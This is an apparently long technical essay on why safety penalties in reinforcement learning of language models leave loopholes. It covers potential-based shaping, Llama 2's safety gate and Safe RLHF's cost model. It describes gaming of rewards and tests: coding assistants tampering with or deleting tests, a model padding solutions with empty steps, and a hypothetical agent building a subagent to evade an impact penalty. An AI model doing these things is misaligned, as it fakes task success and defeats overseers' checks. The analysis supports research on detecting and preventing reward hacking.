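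When a language model receives one score per response, the episode starts with the prompt x and ends after the response, where the potential must be zero. The total shaping is then −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt. It adds the same amount to the score of every response to that prompt, so it does not change the optimal policy.

None of this proves that a policy will exploit a given safety penalty. By the converse theorem, a term outside the potential-based class fails to preserve the optimal policy in some environment, but that may not be the environment the designer uses. If C were correct for every behaviour and λ were large enough, honest repair would be the optimal policy. Without a potential-based term, the designer loses a proof that holds without any knowledge of the environment or the monitor, and has to show instead that the penalty covers the behaviours this policy can reach.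 This is hard to show for a learned penalty.

The two situations also call for different guarantees. Reaching the goal was already the right objective for the bicycle, so its designers needed a bonus that would speed up learning without changing that objective. The coding assistant's reward is wrong wherever it favors tampering, so a term guaranteed not to change the objective would leave that error in place.

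### Shaping before the optimum

Potential shaping might still discourage tampering in practice, because real training stops well before the optimum. Shaping is meant to change what an agent tries first, and an agent that starts out avoiding tampering might finish training without discovering how much reward tampering brings. The guarantee would then describe an optimum that training never reached.

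Many algorithms store a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return that follows. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. A negative potential on tampering is therefore equivalent to a low initial estimate of tampering's value, which the learner corrects as it gains experience with tampering.

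How much a potential helps depends on the rest of the set-up. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25 by 25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential, which should be the best possible choice. They kept this potential the same in every run and varied the initial Q-values. When these were all −1 or all 1, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 training steps. When they were 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, and starting at 0.01 removed that problem. Müller and Kudenko also show that in tasks with a goal, the incentive to finish at the goal rather than in another final state has to come from the original reward, so an incentive to end a coding task honestly would have to come from there too.

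A 2015 method for turning arbitrary advice into a potential ran into a similar difficulty. It learns the potential during training from whatever extra reward an expert supplies, and its inventors claimed that this left the optimal policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and confirmed it on a two-by-two grid, where an expert rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent settled on a suboptimal policy, even with more exploration. With the error corrected, the agent found the optimal policy despite the bad advice, but good advice now slowed its learning.

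Their alternative keeps the advice out of the reward. It biases the agent's choice of actions at the start of training, then reduces the bias to zero. This sped up learning when the advice was good and did no lasting damage when it was bad. If a safety penalty were applied on the same schedule, its effect would disappear during training, and the original reward would still be higher for the unsafe behaviour.

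Early guidance may still be enough to prevent an offence so rare that training seldom samples it, but this protection weakens as training gets longer or exploration improves. A language model that GRPO trains on one score per response does not get this protection at all. From the first update, the term −Φ(x) cancels when GRPO compares responses, so it affects neither the optimum nor the path towards it.

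### Step scores in mathematical training

Shaping can be applied at more points when a language model solves a problem in several steps, because a learned model, called a process reward model, can score each step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in which a policy exploited these scores and the researchers tried a difference-based repair.

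They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and added a process reward model's score for each step. To label steps for the process reward model, they had another language model continue each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step that contributes nothing can easily pass this test, because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

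The trained policy padded its solutions with steps that did nothing to solve the problem. One printed example had a return of about 146, which took well over a hundred steps because no step can score above 1. As with the bicycle's loops, the policy received a bonus for each apparent advance and no penalty for failing to get anywhere.

The table shows accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, when the model gives its most probable answer:

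| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer plus differences of step scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answer plus clipped differences | 31.4% |

The 11.2 per cent figure comes from the first pass through the training data, because performance got even worse after that. The other trained models in the table completed five passes.

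Two familiar remedies did not reliably remove the incentive to pad solutions. Gao and colleagues added repetition or nonsense to a correct solution by hand and compared the returns. With a fixed penalty per step, padded versions could still score higher than the original. Averaging the scores over the number of steps failed in one of the three tests, the one where they repeated the last sentence enough times.

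Their difference-based fix, called Delta, rewards step k with its own score minus the score of step k + 1. When these rewards are summed over a solution, the later scores cancel, as the potentials do in the theorem, leaving the score of the first step plus the reward for a correct answer. Padding the solution with extra steps therefore no longer increases the total.

Delta resembles potential shaping, but its differences are one step late. Potential shaping would compare the solution before and after step k, whereas Delta compares it after step k and after step k + 1. As a result, the return that training assigns to step k is the score of step k plus the reward for a correct answer, as Gao and colleagues prove. The policy chooses step k, so it still gains from writing a step that the process reward model overrates. With true potential shaping, the remaining term would be the score of the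 solution before step k, which the policy can no longer change when it chooses step k.

This departure is deliberate, because Gao and colleagues want the step scores to keep influencing how the model reasons. As a result, Delta limits the benefit from misleading scores without eliminating it. The limit is fairly low in their set-up, where a correct answer has a weight of 5 and the step scores have a weight of 1.

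The other repair, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Steps that score above the threshold then earn nothing, and steps that score below it lose points. This turns the bonus into a learned penalty, so padding no longer raises the reward, but each additional step can lower it. A policy can reduce that loss by reasoning better or by writing fewer steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists too few or overly short steps among the reported forms of reward hacking, alongside meaningless repetition. The survey does not attribute the short solutions to clipping, though this incentive would produce them.

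The repairs mainly undid the damage to accuracy. Gao and colleagues compared the combination of clipping and Delta with training on correct answers alone, using six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. On MATH, the accuracy of the most probable answer changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points, and the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose for all six models, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. These gains are modest compared with the collapse that unrepaired scores caused, and they come from small models from 2024.

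Later designs have tied the step scores more closely to the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for code generation in which the result of running the program determines whether the process reward counts. A policy therefore can't collect the process reward by padding a program that fails. But if the process reward counts whenever the program passes its tests, a policy that tampers with the tests to pass them collects that reward too.

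## Why blocking one behaviour tends to produce a similar one

A penalty for test tampering removes the benefit of one shortcut but leaves in place the reward that made it attractive. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI alignment article on Arbital, explains why a similar behaviour tends to replace the blocked one. Suppose X is the highest-scoring behaviour, and the designers add a penalty P that they think excludes it. The next-best behaviour may then be X′, the option most similar to X that P doesn't cover.

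The article imagines a system that programmers have told to produce human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish for landladies. When the programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for giving anyone heroin, and after its next improvement it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it considers researching a new one. They penalise all psychoactive drugs, and it plans to have a separate machine administer the heroin. As they block each plan, it moves on to paying people to administer the heroin, and then to persuading people to take it voluntarily. After the last patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch is complete, since a more capable system will have more options.

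This argument holds only if the system searches for whatever meets its criterion, there are too many relevant alternatives to list, and the designers lack a complete statement of what they want.

### Searching for whatever meets the criterion

The behaviour that replaces a blocked one is likely to resemble it, because similar behaviours tend to share the property that earned the reward. For example, deleting a failing test lets the test suite pass, and other changes to the same file may do the same. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes the related point that reward hacking often consists of optimising the objective exactly as specified, so it doesn't require a malfunction. However, a pure maximiser moves to the option with the next-highest reward, even if that option is very different from the blocked behaviour.

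Language models trained with a KL penalty only partly meet the condition. Their optimal policy depends on both the reward for each response and how often the reference policy produces it. If the reference policy almost never produces a behaviour similar to the penalised one, the penalty may increase that behaviour less than it increases honest work. A model that only learns to copy honest repairs doesn't meet the condition at all, because it gets no reward for passing the tests.

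Arbital also points to people who respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies with its wording. The article calls law-abiding humans a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, so the example supports the argument only loosely.

### Too many alternatives to list

This second condition fails in tic-tac-toe. If a designer forbids a program from playing in the centre, only eight other squares remain to check, and none is strategically equivalent to the centre. By contrast, nobody can check every chemical that might have an effect like heroin's, or every program that might pass a set of tests.

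A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, contributed the historical example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders, and one of Eurisko's heuristics led Lenat to use warships as the tenders. Damaged ships at the front could then trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The tournament directors changed the rules so that from 1982 ships could no longer trade places so quickly. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved sinking a fleet's own damaged ship so that it would not slow the others.

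A single rule can cover infinitely many alternatives, so their number alone doesn't defeat a penalty. For example, making the test file read-only prevents all edits to it without listing them. But this rule doesn't cover shortcuts that don't touch the file. To cover those too, a designer needs a more general description of what makes a repair dishonest.

### No complete statement of the goal

The argument also fails for chess. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a program can have an exact definition of which final positions count as wins, so its designers don't need a growing list of forbidden moves. Arbital adds that this protection depends on the program playing well enough to use the definition. If a very early chess program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, forbidding that move might only make it throw the queen onto the left edge.

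If designers could define a correct repair exactly, they could reward correct repairs directly and would not need to penalise tampering. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduces a test environment for reward hacking, notes that this would require an exact correctness check on every response, a resource-intensive step that its method avoids.

According to the Arbital article, designers will probably lack such a definition for most things people care about. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary. On this view, human-labelled examples are unlikely to cover all the ways a behaviour can be bad. Jiang and colleagues' monitors were accurate on tasks with editable tests, which suggests that this is too pessimistic for some categories, although their accuracy depended on labelling all shortcut attempts and not only the successful ones.

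A commenter addressed as Paul objected that people were unlikely to build a system that maximises a goal minus some ad hoc penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed". The article's author replied that other designs would probably also end up maximising over a rich set of options. Developers now train language models on R − λC, the kind of objective Paul thought people were unlikely to use, although the KL penalty limits how far training maximises it. Paul's poor prediction of what people would build doesn't weaken the argument against building it.

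### Learning the rule behind the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong asks whether the system could learn what a list of patches has in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. The designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid it to break blue vases, then red ones, then mauve-turquoise ones. Armstrong would instead have the robot treat these patches as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases of any colour. Even the first patch requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognise white vases in every location and lighting condition.

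Armstrong also hopes for much wider inferences. From patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, a system might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether this is possible, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, later developed the idea of extending a concept beyond the context in which it was defined.

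One commenter argued for the proposal on the grounds that neural networks tend to fit the simplest rule that matches their data. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a network should learn that rule instead. Another commenter replied that this helps only when the undesired rule is the more complex one. If people give reward by pressing a button, then "reward comes from the button" fits the data at least as well as "reward comes from good work", and is often simpler. In what appears to be his own later comment, Armstrong says he no longer really agrees with the post.

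The coding assistant shows how this objection applies to a learned penalty. Nearly all the shortcuts that Jiang and colleagues found in tasks with editable tests involved changing the tests. A monitor trained on those tasks could therefore do well with the simple rule "flag any change to the tests", and then miss every shortcut that leaves the tests alone. More examples of the same kind would only reinforce the rule. The designers would need examples where the simple rule and the intended one give different results, and they could only collect these if they had some idea of what the simple rule misses.

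A learned penalty is already a version of Armstrong's proposal, since the monitor generalises from examples of an offence. Whether it penalises a similar offence depends on how it generalises, which its designers cannot tell from the list of examples.

### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues study reward hacking more generally, asking when an imperfect proxy for the true reward is safe to optimise. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some policy π has a strictly higher expected return than another policy π′ under one function and a strictly lower one under the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, so increasing the proxy return can never lower the true return.

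Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

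Roughly, leaving things out is safe only if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing that remains. This condition is hard for a penalty to meet, because a penalty may leave out many kinds of offence. Ignoring differences in value can also be unsafe. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, although the attic and bedroom are truly worth only 2.5 together.

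The safe cases disappear once policies can act at random. Take the coding assistant with λ = 5, where honest repair earns 1 and tampering earns 3 before the penalty. The monitor gives one variety of tampering the correct score of 1 and another a score of only 0.5:

| Behaviour | Penalised reward | Reward with a correct penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 1 | 1 |
| Tampering that the monitor scores correctly | −2 | −2 |
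| Tampering that the monitor underrates | 0.5 | −2 |

If the assistant must always choose the same behaviour, the two columns never rank two options in opposite orders, but they can if it mixes behaviours. A policy that always commits the under-penalised tampering earns a penalised reward of 0.5, while one that repairs honestly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise commits the correctly penalised tampering earns 0.4. With a correct penalty, the first would earn −2 and the second would still earn 0.4. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, which makes the pair hackable.

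Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant across the policies. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If neither condition holds, some small change to these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set always includes policies that differ by such a change.

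The theorem still applies under several natural restrictions, because each leaves an open set of policies, where small changes in every direction remain possible. These include restricting to policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the best, to nearly deterministic policies, or to policies within a given KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every option some probability.

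Skalse and colleagues prove that when training is restricted to a finite list of policies, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, a proxy that gives them different values must rank them either as the true reward does or in reverse. The theorem guarantees only that some such proxy exists, so a designer's penalty may not be one.

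*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to only two policies, the reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. If the optimal policy earns more repaired reward than the reference policy, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The end point of training is therefore no worse than the start, but the proof doesn't cover the policies in between, where real training usually stops.

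A penalty can work even when the pair of rewards is hackable. In the table, honest repair has the highest penalised reward, so a policy trained to the optimum would always repair honestly, and one within 0.1 of the optimum would do so at least 80 per cent of the time. The theorem counts the pair as hackable because of a misranking among other policies, however unlikely training is to encounter it.

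### Optimising only some of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result about how much harm an incomplete reward can cause. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the proxy they give to a robot includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, and a shared resource limit forces trade-offs between attributes.

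Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and none of the attributes can fall below zero:

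| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and quality start so low. After the midway point, the loss in diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in revenue and quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there.

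The damage in this example is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. The paper's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It shows that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough and one other condition holds. For every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute matters less, relative to the resources needed to increase it, as it increases.

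A penalty adds an attribute to the proxy, so the theorem suggests that penalising one offence leaves the pressure on any attributes the designers still haven't included. But its assumptions fit the coding assistant only loosely. The rate of unflagged tampering can't exceed 100 per cent, which limits the loss on that attribute, and the assistant may give up nothing by repairing an easy bug honestly. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues until the proxy reaches its maximum, whereas a KL penalty makes training settle before that point.

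Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two solutions. People can keep updating the proxy, which produces steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Alternatively, the robot can hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the robot would then have to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed.

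### A penalty that overlooks a second agent

Impact penalties are meant to discourage large changes in general, so that designers don't have to list every behaviour to block. One kind penalises an agent for changes in its ability to achieve various other goals. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) describes how an agent could escape such a penalty by building a second agent.

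An agent on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty, weighted by λ, depends on how much easier it has become for the agent to reach a red button, which is eight moves away at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for pressing the red button is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, from the starting position, and 0.9 from an adjacent square. Passing next to the red button therefore adds a penalty of about 0.47λ for that step. If λ is large, the agent does better to take a long detour.

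The agent does even better by staying put and building a second agent that takes the short route. While the second agent passes the red button, the first is still eight moves away, and the penalty is zero. The penalty correctly measures the first agent's power but leaves out the second agent's.

This works only if the first agent gives up some control. If the second agent would obey an order to press the red button, the first could get the button pressed much sooner, and the penalty would return. The method also fails against a penalty for losing power, because the first agent can't hand over its abilities without incurring it. According to Armstrong, the problem arises because the penalty depends on what the agent could do, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. For example, an agent that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past the red button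 without a second agent.

Building the second agent may itself incur a penalty. In an earlier post, *In theory*, Armstrong assumes that the first agent can build it in a single action. The second agent dismantles itself if the first starts pursuing one of the goals that the penalty measures, so the first agent's measured power doesn't change. He concedes that building the second agent in practice is the part of his argument most open to criticism. He expects a superintelligent agent to manage it in most situations, on the weak grounds that nobody has proved it impossible.

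A designer could add a penalty for building a second agent. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong replies that this requires a general definition of such an agent, which he considers an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem. The added penalty would also have to exceed any penalty the first agent would incur by not building the second.

### From an available alternative to a learned one

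When a policy can choose among very many behaviours and its designers can't fully define the good ones, the penalty probably leaves some alternative uncovered. A particular training run may not find that alternative, because reward can reinforce only what the policy produces during training.

Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find and which would do no harm. They suggest measuring hackability in proportion to the chance that training encounters the misranked policies. That chance depends on the reference policy, the algorithm and the length of training, none of which appears in the theorem.

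Experiments have found both broad and narrow effects from penalties. In *Countdown-Code*, fixed penalties for detected hacking kept the hacking rate below 20 per cent, and the reduction carried over to other coding benchmarks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) added penalties one at a time as new habits appeared in a counselling model. One habit kept spreading until a penalty explicitly covered it.

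## What sets the scope of a learned penalty

Designers fix much of a learned penalty's scope before reinforcement learning begins. They choose the prompts for the training examples, decide which responses count as offences, set a cut-off for the score, and write the gate. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes these choices for Llama 2-Chat, a family of Meta chat models that newer ones have since replaced. The paper gives the exact rule and threshold, so readers can work out what the penalty covered.

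### Where the examples come from

For each comparison, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses from different variants of the model. For the safety data, Meta instructed them to focus on adversarial prompts, which try to draw out an unsafe response. The examples therefore cover the attacks annotators thought of and the ways the model responded at the time. They are less likely to include unsafe responses to ordinary requests, such as tampering with tests when the user only asks for a repair.

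In *Safe RLHF*, the first prompts came mainly from public safety datasets. After some training, the model handled most of these well, so from the second round on, researchers attacked the model themselves (red-teaming) and added prompts that exposed failures missing from the original data. They had started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, partly because it gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt, and a cost model needs examples of both. If the current policy never commits a certain offence, the data will contain no examples of it, even if they include a prompt that could elicit it.

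### What the labels count as an offence

Annotators for *Safe RLHF* checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They would normally have labelled a response safe if its harm fell outside these categories. The cost model would then learn to give such responses a low cost, which is worse than having no examples of them.

Longer lists of categories or rules leave out less. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) count 19 categories in a later Peking University dataset, 21 general safety rules at OpenAI and 133 principles at Anthropic. Even a long list of harms to people may omit a coding assistant's deletion of a failing test. A penalty can also miss behavior in a listed category if the labels mark only some instances of it, as happened when monitors for test tampering learned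 only from successful exploits.

Llama 2's safety data consist of pairs of responses that annotators compared and labelled as safe or unsafe. In 18 per cent of the pairs, annotators preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. Both responses were safe in 47 per cent and both unsafe in 35 per cent. Most comparisons therefore taught the reward model to rank two safe responses or two unsafe ones, and gave it less information about where the line between safe and unsafe lies. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response.

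The resulting safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5 per cent of held-out safety pairs. The rate was 94.3 per cent when annotators had called one response significantly better, and 55.3 per cent when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most. However, reinforcement learning often compares several responses from one policy to the same prompt, and these may be more alike than responses from two model variants. An update can then depend on small score differences between responses that the model ranks little better than chance.

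### Llama 2's two reward models and its gate

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two goals can conflict. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, may be helpful to the user and still unsafe. Each model gives a response y to a prompt x a score between 0 and 1, here written R_s for safety and R_h for helpfulness. Training then uses only one of the two:

- R_s(x, y), if x carries a safety tag or R_s(x, y) is below 0.15
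- R_h(x, y), otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. With made-up scores, the rule works as follows:

| Prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Untagged | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Untagged | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Untagged | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

This gate replaces one score with another, so it has no weight λ. The effective penalty is the gap between the two scores, which can have the wrong sign. For example, on an untagged prompt, a flagged response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a higher reward than an unflagged one with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

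The last two rows of the table show how much the reward depends on the cut-off. Before training, Meta converts each score p to log(p/(1 − p)) and then rescales the results, a step called whitening. On the converted scale, 0.14 becomes −1.8 and 0.90 becomes 2.2. Raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 therefore adds 4 points to the reward before whitening, and raising it further to 0.99 adds nothing. The policy receives those 4 points even if the response is no safer and the safety model has misjudged it.

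On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses that the 0.15 threshold flagged were unsafe (its precision), but it flagged only 55 per cent of the unsafe responses (its recall). The unsafe responses it missed would still receive their safety score on a tagged prompt, but on an untagged one they would receive their helpfulness score, which could be high. A higher threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more safe responses.

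These figures come from safety prompts, but the threshold only makes a difference on untagged ones, and precision depends on how common unsafe responses are. If the test set has the same mix as the rest of the safety data, about 44 per cent of its responses are unsafe, and the threshold flags about 5 per cent of the safe ones. If these error rates also hold on ordinary prompts, where perhaps 1 response in 100 is unsafe, only about 9 per cent of the flagged responses would be unsafe. The error rates may differ on ordinary prompts, since the annotators wrote the safety examples with attacks in mind.

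To extend the safety model beyond those attacks, Meta mixed in 10 per cent helpfulness data, which made the model more accurate on pairs where both responses were safe.

### A cost model with an adjustable weight

*Safe RLHF* has no such gate. Its cost model scores the responses to every prompt in training, whether or not the prompt concerns safety. The cost model also has a definite zero point, because its training combines comparisons with absolute labels. For a single response, the absolute part of the loss is

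−log σ(s · C(x, y)),

where s is +1 if annotators labelled the response harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. This treats each response as if annotators had compared it with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary, which has a cost of 0. Harmful responses should therefore score above 0 and harmless ones below.

Ideally, no response would have a cost above 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this for every response, so the method limits the average instead:

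E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a margin that the designers choose. Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. With d = 0, nine responses at −1 and one at +5 average −0.4, which satisfies the constraint.

The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The designers therefore don't have to guess a fixed weight, but the adjustment relies on the measured cost. Suppose the policy moves to an offence that the cost model scores at −3, and the measured average drops below the limit. λ then falls, which weakens the penalty for the offences that the cost model does recognise. The policy can commit more of those before they push the average back above the limit and λ rises again.

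Chittepu and colleagues list later methods that replace the limit on the average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. A constraint on the whole distribution could prevent the offsetting in the example above, but it would not correct the −3.

### Scores on inputs outside the data

Meta built a reward model by replacing a chat model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Such a model scores any text, including kinds of text absent from its training data. For example, a safety model for chat will also score a program that deletes a failing test, but the score doesn't show whether the program is honest. Unless the designers add a separate estimate of uncertainty, nothing distinguishes such a score from a reliable one.

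In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses. Accuracy dropped on both, and the model was more sensitive to unfamiliar responses. Reinforcement learning can keep the same prompts while changing the responses, so it tends to produce the more damaging kind of shift.

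Scores can also be unreliable because a question doesn't apply. Rule-based rewards divide a judgement into written rules, and a language model scores each response against them. The designers can read and edit the rules, which they can't do with a model fitted to comparisons. But each rule applies to only some conversations. Li and colleagues studied this problem while using rules to label pairs of responses for training a reward model.

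Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. They first asked another language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, to score each response from 0 to 1 on each rule, but it mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. To get finer scores, they asked it whether the response followed the rule and used the probability it gave to "Yes" rather than "No". This probability sometimes fluctuated when the rule was irrelevant to the conversation, for example when a rule about protecting animals was applied to a conversation about cybercrime. Li and colleagues don't report how large these fluctuations were.

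Li and colleagues then added a third option, "Irrelevant", which greatly reduced the probabilities of both "Yes" and "No" in such cases. To see why this helps, suppose the model gives 97 per cent to "Irrelevant", 2 per cent to "Yes" and 1 per cent to "No". With only "Yes" and "No" available in the same ratio, "Yes" would get 67 per cent. If a trivial change of wording swapped the two small figures, "Yes" would fall to 33 per cent. Their new score, the probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", would move only from 0.01 to −0.01.

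The new score still combines two cases, because it is near zero both when the rule is irrelevant and when the model is evenly split between "Yes" and "No". That does little harm when the score is only used to compare two responses. A penalty would need to distinguish the cases, for instance by using the probability of "No" alone, which is near 0 in the first case and near 0.5 in the second.

A large difference in score also need not mean that a response broke a rule. For each pair, Li and colleagues choose the five rules on which the two responses differ most, with some preference for relevant rules. In one of their examples, a user asks for topics for a short video about pets. One of the five chosen rules concerns privacy, and the responses' scores on it differ by 0.53 out of a possible 2. One response mentions pet cameras, which may explain the difference, but neither violates anyone's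 privacy. In another example, a user asks for replies in the style of Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. The chosen rules favour politeness, so the friendlier reply scores higher.

Selecting rules in this way raised the reward model's score on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, to 95.1, compared with 93.9 when all 100 rules counted equally. However, its accuracy on harmless prompts that contained alarming words was 93.2 per cent, down from 96.4 per cent for the model that Li and colleagues started from. The reward model had become more likely to rank an unnecessary refusal above an answer on those prompts.

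### A design from 2026

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Their reward for safety has four parts, and a language model grades each of them:

- whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request
- whether the reasoning and the answer are free of malicious content
- whether the two are consistent with each other
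- whether the answer offers constructive advice along with a clear refusal

The reward is a weighted sum of these grades. Sun and colleagues argue that a single safety score for the whole response invites reward hacking. To make the grading more accurate, they have a different language model write guidance for each prompt in advance, including a list of harmful content a response might contain. The grader can then look for specific harms, although the quality of the list limits how much this helps.

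The source of the prompt determines which reward applies. Responses to prompts from a pool of harmful requests receive the safety reward. A second pool covers mathematics, coding and other subjects, and responses to its prompts are rewarded for correct answers or for programs that produce the right output. A coding assistant trained this way would get no safety score on its coding tasks, so the penalty would not cover test tampering. Llama 2's gate, by contrast, checked the safety score even on untagged prompts.

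Before reinforcement learning, the method drops prompts on which the grader already gives the model high scores, because the model has little left to learn from them. If the grader misses some kind of offence, prompts that elicit it can also get high scores, and the method may drop them along with the prompts that the model handles well.

Another step limits the safety training. Sun and colleagues compute one update to the model's parameters from the safety prompts and another from the reasoning prompts. When the two updates conflict, the method removes the part of the safety update that would lower the reasoning reward. For example, if the reasoning reward increases along the first of two coordinates, a safety update of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This protects the model's mathematical ability. But if test tampering earned reward on the coding prompts, a safety update that discouraged tampering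 would conflict with the reasoning update, and the method would weaken the safety update.

Sun and colleagues report that their research method gave better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals than earlier methods on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Developers of commercial models may use different designs.

### Accuracy on one distribution, training on another

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an early demonstration of how a reward model can fail as the policy changes. The experiment used Atari games, where the game's score shows the true return. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the agent's return according to the reward model rose while its game score plummeted. The frozen model was the best of several, so the failure was not simply the result of picking a poor one.

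Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's responses change. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week and gathered data from the latest version of the model before training the next. As a check, it also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that its own scores were diverging from human preferences. Touvron and colleagues suggest the repeated updates may have helped prevent such divergence.

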